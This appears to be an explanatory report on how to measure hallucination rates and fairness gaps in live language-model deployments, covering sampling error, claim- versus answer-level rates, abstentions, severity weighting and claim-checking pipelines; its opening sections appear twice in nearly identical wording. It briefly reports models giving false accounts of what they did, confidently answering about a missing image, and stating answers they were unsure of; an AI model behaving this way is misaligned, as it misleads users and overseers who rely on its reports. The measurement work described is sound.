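# Measuring hallucination rates and fairness gaps in live language-model deployments

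## What does it mean to measure hallucination or fairness in a live system?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text one short fragment at a time. Companies use these models as chat assistants, search helpers and customer-service agents. Some of their answers contain untrue statements, usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A related worry is that some groups of users may receive more of them than others. If people who write in one dialect, or from one country, get wrong answers more often, the assistant serves them worse, even if its average accuracy looks good.

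An organisation that runs an assistant would like to measure how often its answers are wrong and how much that rate differs between groups of users. Both figures describe production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with a deployed system. They are estimates that depend on how evaluators pick conversations, decide what counts as a mistake and find out what the truth was.

### How a deployed assistant answers, and what its operator keeps

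When a user types a question into a chat product, the operator's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally never sees) and may add notes from earlier conversations or web pages fetched by a search step. It sends all of this to a model, and filters may then alter or block the output. The product may also use several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety and testing document, a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower "reasoning" model, and smaller versions took over once a user had reached a usage limit. So two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may get answers from different models.

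Operators typically log the text of the conversation, the time, the model version, any searches or other tool calls, and some account details such as language or country. They can also log users' reactions, such as switching from one model to another, which is one of the signals OpenAI uses to train its router. Operators can also replay stored conversations with a new model to get some idea of how it will behave on real requests before they release it. Before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from recent traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically.

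The log has no field for whether an answer was true, and it usually has none for the user's ethnicity or first language, though these facts matter most for measuring hallucination and fairness. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a user who believed a false answer has no reason to complain.

### Why a benchmark score is not a rate in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. For several reasons, a score of 90% does not mean that the model will be wrong one time in ten in use.

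A model can fail to answer a question correctly without making an error, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, at 24% and 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% incorrectly and abstained on the other 52%.

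Measuring a live system also requires choosing which questions to test it on. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that runs its own model for internal teams and found that existing benchmarks did not match those teams' requests.

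## What does it mean to measure hallucination or fairness in a live system?

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text one short fragment at a time. Companies use these models as chat assistants, search helpers and customer-service agents, and some of their answers contain untrue statements. These are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A related worry is that an assistant may serve some users worse than others. People who write in one dialect, or from one country, might get wrong answers more often, even if the assistant's average accuracy looks good.

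Measuring hallucination and fairness in a live system means estimating how often its answers are wrong and how much that rate differs between groups of users. Both estimates describe production traffic, meaning the conversations that real users have with a deployed system. They depend on how evaluators choose which conversations to check, decide what counts as a mistake and find out what the truth was.

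### How a deployed assistant answers, and what its operator keeps

When a user types a question into a chat product, the operator's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally never sees). It may also add notes from earlier conversations and web pages fetched by a search before it sends everything to a model. Filters may then alter or block the output. A product may also use several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document that came with that model, describes a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower "reasoning" model, with smaller versions taking over once a user reached a usage limit. So two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may get answers from different models.

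Operators typically log the text of the conversation, the time, the model version, any searches or other tool calls, and some account details such as language or country. They can also log users' reactions. For example, OpenAI trains its router on signals that include users switching from one model to another. Before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI also took de-identified conversations from recent traffic, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method, called a replay, gives some idea of how a model will behave on real requests before users have access to it.

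The log does not record whether an answer was true, and it usually does not record the user's ethnicity or first language, though these facts matter most for measuring hallucination and fairness. Complaints are a poor substitute for a record of accuracy, since a user who believed a false answer has no reason to complain.

### Why a benchmark score is not a rate in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A score of 90% means the model answered 90% of those questions correctly, but for several reasons its error rate in use may differ from 10%.

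A response that earns no mark isn't necessarily an error, because the model may have abstained by declining to answer or saying that it did not know. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on the other 52%.

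The choice of questions also matters. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose own model serves many internal teams. Its engineers found that existing benchmarks did not match what those teams asked for, so they built a test of tool use that matched the traffic by subject, number of tools on offer, stage of the dialogue and depth of the task.

Developers also pick test items because they are hard. This helps them find faults, but the results can't be used to estimate how common those faults are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, and says that the resulting error rates should be far higher than those in production. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how large the gap can be. It reports GPT-5.2's rate of deception, a category that includes invented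 facts and citations as well as false reports of what the model did. The rate was 1.6% in real traffic, 5.4% on an adversarial set drawn from production, and 88.8% on questions about an image that the testers had removed, where the prompt also demanded a strict output format.

Fairness tests have the same problem. In one that OpenAI runs, a user gives a name more common among men or among women, and a grading model looks for harmful stereotypes in how the replies differ. The company chose more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten before publishing it. This is better than publishing the raw score, but OpenAI selected the prompts for the bias they drew from an older, smaller model, and the factor of ten may not hold for a new one.

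Finally, researchers may test a different system from the one people use. Most reach a model through its API, the programmers' interface, which bypasses much of the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the ranking of two models could change. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%). The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from differences between versions. That uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain, but it matters much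 less to someone who only wants to know how the chat product performs.

They had also switched off memory and, where they could, web search, which many users leave on. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with and without search on two bias and safety benchmarks and found that search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Running each prompt three times gave inconsistent answers for up to 21% of prompts.

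### Claims, errors and ground truth

An answer usually makes several claims, and some may be right while others are wrong. A claim is a statement that someone can check on its own. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for novels about alienation and surrealism. The claim about his novels is true, but the claim about the prize is false because Jon Fosse won it.

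A factual error is a false claim about the world. An ungrounded claim is one that the documents given to the system, or cited by it, do not support, whether or not it is true. Another case from Liu and colleagues shows how a claim can be true but ungrounded. A model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering would mark it as correct. When a model faithfully repeats a mistake in its source, the claim is grounded but false.

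This report uses "hallucination" for both. The field uses the word more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would keep the word for confident errors and count "I don't know" separately. Of the 24 lead authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two should be separated, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

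Liu and colleagues make the reference explicit by having the evaluator first state what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the world at large) and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim $c$ in an answer $y$ then gets a verdict of true, false or unknown, and $y$ counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In the Holmes case, the evaluator therefore has to choose between the passage and the world before counting anything. The "unknown" verdict keeps claims that nobody managed to verify from automatically counting as errors.

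Ground truth here means the label that an evaluation treats as correct when it scores an answer. The person or program that assigned that label may have been mistaken. Staff cannot read every answer when a system produces a million a month, so operators often use a judge, a language model that labels the answers of other models.

A fairness gap is a difference in answer quality between two groups of users. The simplest measure is one group's error rate minus the other's. Some tests instead keep the prompt fixed and change only a hint about who is asking.

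### The target quantity

A hallucination rate depends on what is counted and which conversations are included. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) presents labels for 400 real dialogues with 25 models, containing 800 question-answer pairs, and the same labels give several different rates. Of the 800 pairs, 251 contain a hallucination, or 31.4%. Only 157 pairs conflict with the facts, as opposed to the user's input or the earlier conversation, so counting only factual errors gives 19.6%. Counted by dialogue, the rate for all kinds of hallucination is 40.8% (163 of 400), and it is 60% for dialogues on mathematics and number problems.

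A rate is therefore meaningful only when its definition fixes which error is counted, per what unit, over which conversations, and in what period. Together, these define the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. A usable estimand would be the share of answers with at least one factual error among all answers that the assistant gave to logged-in users in October.

A measurement should state the period it covers because operators keep changing their systems, often without notice. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues submitted matching prompts to the API and the chat window within seconds of each other. A measurement should also specify what "the assistant" includes. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) treats the evaluated unit as a whole configuration, including the model, its tools, its prompts and its budget, so a score for one configuration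 is not a score for the model inside it.

### A worked example and its margin of error

Suppose an information assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a month, each with five checkable claims. Group A makes up 80% of its users and group B the other 20%. Users in both groups ask questions equally often, so group A receives 800,000 answers and group B 200,000. Unknown to the operator, 6% of the answers, or 60,000, contain at least one factual error. Knowing this overall rate would not be enough to tell whether the groups' error rates differ, because it is consistent with 6% in both groups and with 5% in group A and 10% in group B.

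The operator draws 1,000 answers at random and has them checked perfectly. If $k$ of the $n$ answers contain an error, the estimate is the proportion $\hat p = k/n$. Say that 60 do, which gives 6%. Another draw might have turned up 52 or 71, and the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from draw to draw. It is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For scores that can only be 1 (error) or 0 (no error) this comes to

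$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}} \approx 0.0075,$$

or about 0.75 points. The 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the operator can report 6% plus or minus about 1.5 points, roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. If many analysts each drew their own 1,000 answers and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

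Precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the volume of traffic, so 1,000 answers drawn from a hundred million would give an estimate about as precise. Halving the interval takes four times as many answers, and estimates for small groups are less precise. About 200 of the 1,000 answers come from group B, and at the same 6% rate that group's interval is plus or minus 3.3 points.

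The interval's meaning again depends on the target. If the operator had checked all million answers from October, October's rate would have no sampling error, but November's would still be uncertain. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a fixed set of items that matters for its own sake, as in an audit, from a set that stands in for a wider population. In work for the US standards institute, NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger universe of questions like them (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider universe.

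### What the margin of error leaves out

The 1.5 points cover only random sampling error. They are the full margin of error only if the operator has counted the right thing, sampled at random and marked every answer correctly. In practice, the metric, the sample and the ground truth all have problems, and any of these can move a result by more than chance does.

A measured hallucination rate depends on the unit being counted. When OpenAI tested its model o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, 12.7% of the claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of the responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Measured rates also depend on the sample. The GPT-5.2 deception rate mentioned earlier more than tripled, from 1.6% to 5.4%, when the testers moved from ordinary traffic to an adversarial set.

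Ground truth is the hardest of these to see from outside. OpenAI used a judge with web access for its GPT-5 tests, and people who independently assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may well be right, but a quarter of the verdicts still depend on whether one trusts the judge or the people. In the invented example, a judge that caught every real error but also flagged one sound answer in twenty would produce a rate of about 10.7% instead of the true 6%. Checking 100,000 answers with that judge would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.2 points, but it would still be centred on 10.7%.

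## What should be counted as a hallucination, and per what?

Even with a judge that never made a mistake, the operator in the invented example would have to decide which errors to count and what to divide the count by. These decisions can move the reported rate from about 1% to 6% for the same answers, and they can reverse the ranking of two models.

### False claims and ungrounded claims

Suppose an assistant that searches the web before answering makes 1,000 claims. Of these, 12 are false, and 4 of those 12 accurately repeat a mistake on a page it cites. Another 30 are true, but the cited pages don't support them. The share of false claims is 1.2%, while the share of ungrounded claims is 3.8%, because it includes the 30 unsupported true claims and excludes the 4 copied mistakes.

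The right choice depends on what people use the system for. A law firm that uses an assistant to summarise contracts should count ungrounded claims, since a true statement about the law is still an error if the summary attributes it to a contract that doesn't contain it. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine needs a true answer, even if the cited page is wrong. The remedies also differ, since better sources would remove the 4 copied mistakes but might not reduce the 30 unsupported claims.

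The two counts can differ widely for the same release. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports results from Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries of a supplied document depart from it. GPT-5 scored 1.4% and GPT-4o 1.49%, almost the same. But OpenAI counted false claims on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and found a rate 26% lower for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, than for GPT-4o. A model can become more accurate about the world without getting better at sticking to a text, especially if its predecessor already did that well.

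### From wrong claims to wrong answers

The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. Suppose that each claim is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then each claim is right with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ claims in an answer are right with probability $(1-p)^k$. All other answers contain an error, so the response-level rate is

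$$R = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The invented assistant makes five claims per answer. If 1.2% of its claims are wrong, $R = 1-0.988^5 \approx 0.059$, or about 6%. An operator could truthfully publish either the 1.2% rate per claim or the 6% rate per answer.

In practice errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people of the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the list of books wrong together. The assistant makes 5 million claims a month, so a 1.2% rate means 60,000 wrong ones. If every wrong claim sits in a different answer, 60,000 answers contain an error, which is 6% of the million. If the affected answers contain two wrong claims on average, there are 30,000 of them, or 3%. And if the model gets all five claims wrong whenever it gets any wrong, only 12,000 answers are affected, or 1.2%. In general,

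$$R = \frac{\bar k\,p}{m},$$

where $\bar k$ is the average number of claims per answer and $m$ is the average number of wrong claims in the answers that have any. This second formula needs no assumption of independence, but an operator has to look at whole answers to learn $m$.

Errors also cluster because some questions are harder than others. If the claim-level rate is 0.2% for nine-tenths of the answers and 10.2% for the remaining tenth, the average is still 1.2%, but the response-level rate falls from 5.9% to 5.1%.

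Length has the opposite effect. If the assistant makes ten claims per answer and 1.2% of them are still wrong, the response-level rate rises from 5.9% to 11.4%. At twenty claims it is 21.5%, though the claim-level rate is unchanged and users get four times as many correct facts as before. Whether they are worse off depends on how they use the answer. If someone forwards the whole answer to a client, one wrong claim may spoil it, so the response-level rate is the relevant one. For someone who wants a single fact from the answer, the claim-level rate is more relevant.

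One weakness of the claim-level rate is that it depends on how finely the judge divides the text. Suppose an answer says that two brothers founded a company in Oslo in 1998, and the year is wrong. The judge could count one wrong claim out of one, or one out of three if it separates the founders, the place and the year. A model could also lower its rate by adding obvious truths. In a separate test on open-ended questions, OpenAI had its judge list only the claims relevant to the prompt, which makes this padding less effective.

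The hallucination rate also depends on whether claims are pooled across answers or each answer's rate is averaged. For example, one answer might have 20 claims, 1 of them wrong, and another a single claim that is wrong. Pooling the claims gives 2 wrong out of 21, or 9.5%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 5% and 100%, gives 52.5%. OpenAI pools the claims, so long answers carry more weight in its figures.

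### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic

In August 2025 OpenAI published both rates for four models, measured on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled. It counted a claim as wrong if it contained a minor or major error, but counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a major error. The table's last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's numbers, and the final one applies the formula for independent errors to the average number of claims.

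| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 66% |

The last column is several times larger than the published response-level rate. Clustering and the exclusion of minor errors must each explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's chart has no figure for answers with any error, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The 4.8% rate means that about 95% of gpt-5-thinking's answers had no errors that the judge considered major. The share with no errors at all is lower.

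The choice of rate also affects comparisons between models. The newer reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's per claim and 78% lower per response. o3 had a slightly lower rate than GPT-4o per claim (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher one per response (22.0% against 20.6%). Both differences between o3 and GPT-4o are small and may be noise, but o3 also made about one more claim per response, which would tend to produce such a reversal.

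OpenAI tested the same model again four months later. Lyubimova's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives the values from the chart in the GPT-5.2 system card. GPT-5 Thinking now had errors in 1.1% of its claims, a quarter of the August rate, and major errors in 7.3% of its answers, up by half from August.

A change in the model alone seems unlikely to explain this. At 7.5 claims per answer, a 1.1% rate means about 8 wrong claims in every 100 answers. For 7 of those 100 answers to contain a major error, nearly every wrong claim would have to be a major error in a different answer. In August, there were 34 wrong claims per 100 answers, but fewer than 5 of those answers had a major error. More likely, the later test divided answers into more claims or defined major errors differently. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets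 and policies change, and that safety scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The same caution should apply to its hallucination rates.

Even the word "error" means different things in different documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's ChatGPT answers were "without errors" when it could search, against 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The remaining 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking matches the figure Lyubimova gives for its answers with a major error, so "without errors" probably means without *major* errors. When they couldn't search, the two models were almost level, at 88.0% and 87.3%.

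### When claims improve and answers do not

By 2026 OpenAI was also reporting both per-claim and per-answer error rates on the harder conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per answer.

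That explanation works arithmetically, though on hard prompts there is a second cause. The following numbers are invented, and they read "23% more likely to be correct" as 23% fewer wrong claims. (Taken literally, the phrase would require at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims to have been wrong.)

| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per answer | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20.0% | 8 | 83% |
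| Middle | 13.4% | 8 | 68% |
| Newest | 10.3% | 10 | 66% |

From the oldest model to the middle one, wrong claims fall by 33% but answers with an error fall by only 18%, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, even though the answers don't get longer. The second drop is smaller because many of the answers had several errors to begin with, and removing one of three errors doesn't make an answer correct. From the middle model to the newest, answers with an error fall by only 3% because each answer contains two more claims. If answers had stayed at eight claims, the drop would have been 15%.

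So GPT-5.5 was a real improvement for a user who wants one fact, but almost no improvement for a user who needs the whole answer to be right. Quoting both percentages makes this clear, while quoting only the 23% or only the 3% would give a poor idea of what had changed.

Some announcements use a third measure, the number of wrong claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model for everyday chat, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. A model can reduce this number by being right more often or by saying less. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers used about 30% fewer words. If the number of claims fell by the same 30%, the claim-level rate fell by only about 32%.

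But answers to the prompts in question may not have become shorter. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters, up from 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The only way to settle this is to publish the number of claims from the same test.

OpenAI already corrects HealthBench scores for length, which biases them in the opposite direction because a long answer has more chances to include something the marking scheme rewards. The correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of five models, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After the correction, it has the lowest score, 50.9. OpenAI applies no such correction to the hallucination rates in the card, although they are just as sensitive to length.

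### Whether to count abstentions

An abstention contains no false claim, so counting it in the denominator lowers the error rate. OpenAI's full SimpleQA results, from its models answering without web access, show the size of this effect. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
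| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | +8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | −20 |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini rank in opposite orders on accuracy and error rate, and OpenAI cites this to argue that scoring should penalise a confident error more than an admission of uncertainty. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is therefore always the better policy when only accuracy counts, and developers who compete on accuracy will end up with models that guess.

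A simple scoring rule with this penalty gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then gains by answering only if $q > \lambda(1-q)$, which means $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 3$ when it is more than 75% sure. Almost any penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini, because its accuracy is only 2 percentage points lower while its error rate is 49 percentage points lower.

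The objection is that a developer can lower the error rate by making a model refuse more questions. A model that refused every question would have an error rate of zero. In the table, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest model, is wrong on 31% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking is wrong on 40%, so by error rate alone the small model is better. But it answers only 11% correctly, and when it attempts an answer it is wrong 74% of the time, nearly as often as o4-mini.

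Penalizing wrong answers doesn't justify ranking these models by error rate. For gpt-5-thinking-mini to score above gpt-5-thinking, a wrong answer would have to lose about 2.4 times as many points as a correct one gains. With that penalty, both models score below zero, so a model that always refused to answer would beat them. Someone who thinks errors are that bad shouldn't use either model for questions like these without a search tool.

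Anthropic scores factual benchmarks by correct answers minus wrong ones, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of its system cards. This is the case $\lambda = 1$. In a more recent Anthropic result on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score was only slightly lower. An operator choosing between the two models would need the accuracy and error rate as well as the net score.

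Answers that make few claims are harder to detect than refusals. If the invented assistant made two claims per answer instead of five, its response-level rate would drop from 5.9% to 2.4%, even though each claim would be no more accurate. Counting the correct claims per answer helps detect this. In the August 2025 test, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for o3, so very little of its improvement came from saying less. The result for gpt-5-main is less clear, because it made 5.9 correct claims per answer, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o, and about 16% fewer claims overall. Some of its 44% reduction in answers with a major error may reflect shorter answers.

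Whether an abstention is a good answer depends on whether the model could have answered. In OpenAI's missing-image test, abstaining was the only correct response. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed a strict output format, such as a bare integer, and 54% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.1 Thinking failed about 34% of the time in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the newer model prioritized the format instruction over abstaining. An operator whose system prompt requires a number in every reply may therefore be causing some of the hallucinations it measures.

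Hedged answers fall between an error and an abstention. "I think it was 1987, but please check" is wrong if the year was 1989, but does less harm than stating 1987 as fact. If only confident errors count, as Kim and colleagues propose, the judge has to label each answer's confidence as well as its truth. An answer's wording is an imperfect guide to the model's confidence. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

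### Severity, and how many people are affected

Splitting errors into minor and major is the crudest kind of severity weighting, with a weight of 0 for one and 1 for the other. A finer scheme gives each error a weight, adds up the weights and divides by the number of answers. The difficulty is that the weights can decide the result. Suppose two versions of the invented assistant each give a million answers, with at most one error per answer:

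| Errors | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Major | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers with an error | 6.0% | 5.1% |

Version 2 has the lower response-level rate. If a major error counts as five minor ones, version 2 is also better on a weighted score as long as a dangerous error counts as fewer than 7.5 minor ones. Above 7.5, version 1 is better. Few people would accept 2,000 more dangerous answers a month to get 11,000 fewer lesser mistakes, but no statistical method can determine how much each type of error should count. An operator that publishes a weighted score should also publish the count for each type, so that readers can apply their own weights.

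Another approach is to measure the serious cases separately, so that a single average doesn't hide differences between them and other cases. OpenAI reports results for three sets of difficult prompts: one heavy in factual questions, one of conversations flagged by users, and one of high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna reduced factual error rates by over 60% on the high-stakes set, but by only about 30% on the other two.

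OpenAI has also begun to report whether a new model repeats the particular error that a user flagged, which gives weight to mistakes that users noticed and objected to. In July 2026, OpenAI found that on conversations with flagged errors, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged error significantly less often. These results suggest that many answers replaced the flagged error with a different one. A team that measured only repeats would think it had nearly solved the problem, even though it had mostly fixed errors it already knew about.

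None of these measures shows how many people receive a wrong answer. Suppose half of the assistant's million answers go to 1,000 heavy users, who ask 500 questions each and get errors in 2% of answers. The other half go to 100,000 light users, who ask 5 questions each and get errors in 10%. The response-level rate is 6%, but the error rate averaged across users is 9.9%, because nearly all users are light users. If their errors are independent, about 41% of light users get at least one wrong answer during the month.

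Counting by answers gives a user who received 100 answers 100 times the weight of a user who received one. That is reasonable if the operator wants to know how much false information the system puts out. Each person should usually count once if the operator wants to know how well the system serves people, which includes any comparison between groups of users.

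## How is an answer checked when there is no reference answer?

Benchmark designers choose questions that suit an answer key. SimpleQA, for instance, takes only questions whose answers should stay the same over time. Users' questions aren't selected this way. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a test by a British group that publishes tax guidance, describes an exchange with GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's public assistant. The testers wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their heating payment. The assistant said no. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so the answer is right for someone who has only the pension and may be wrong for someone who also rents out a flat. An evaluator can't tell from the conversation whether the user has other income.

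Other questions lack a reference answer because the right answer changes over time, or because there are many good answers, as with a request to explain how a statistical method handles missing data. On a disputed point in medicine, two respectable sources may contradict each other. Evaluators have to use something else in place of a reference answer, and their choice affects the rate they report.

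### Checking an answer claim by claim

The most common substitute is to split the answer into claims and look for evidence on each. Suppose someone asks the invented assistant about the library in the fictional town of Marlow Bay. It replies, "Ada Lind designed the library as well as the town hall. It opened in 1931 and holds about 40,000 books. It is open on Sundays, and it's a lovely place to spend an afternoon."

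A model first lists the answer's checkable claims. It leaves out the lovely afternoon, which is an opinion, and keeps five claims: two about what Lind designed, and one each about the opening year, the number of books and Sundays. Current models do this step well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The model had also missed three claims.

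Next, each claim has to make sense by itself. "It opened in 1931" could refer to the library or the town hall. If the town hall opened in 1931 and the library in 1934, a checker that attaches "it" to the wrong building will pass a false claim. *TriQua* (2026) tests for this by having a judge read only the extracted claim and look for words that refer to something outside it. A claim that mentions "other conferences" fails if the original text names them, but passes if the original is just as vague. Some pipelines drop sentences that can't be turned into self-contained claims. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, lets the model return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a list of claims. These sentences are then left out of the denominator, and there is no reason to think that vague sentences are wrong as often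 as clear ones.

The checker then has to find evidence, read it and give a verdict. Methods for this have changed a good deal. *FActScore* (2023) did no searching and compared every claim with one chosen source. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in an answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, the answer's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. An answer with 20 claims, 17 of them in the source, scores 0.85. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answered, so abstentions drop out. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. That is reasonable for a biography checked against an encyclopedia. It is much less reasonable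 for questions about tax or medicine.

SAFE, a checker released in 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the results, and writes another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The model gets only the snippets shown under each link, so it can't use a table or footnote further down the linked page. In one case, SAFE rejected a claim about particle physics that the full text of the cited article supported, because the snippets showed only that the article was a general review.

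Failures like this can dominate the result. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on claims from long research reports written by AI agents. SAFE passed only 41% of the supported claims, partly because snippet-based checkers tend to label a claim "unsupported" when a search finds nothing useful. An agent that made only true claims of this kind would have had a measured error rate of about 59%. The paper's own checker, which reads whole documents, passed 88%. It had also helped to revise the benchmark's labels, which may have raised its score relative to the others.

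*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model is told to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, the judge searches up to five times for each claim, opens the full text of web pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and supports the claim. The test treats a claim that fails either check as a hallucination, so it measures ungrounded claims.

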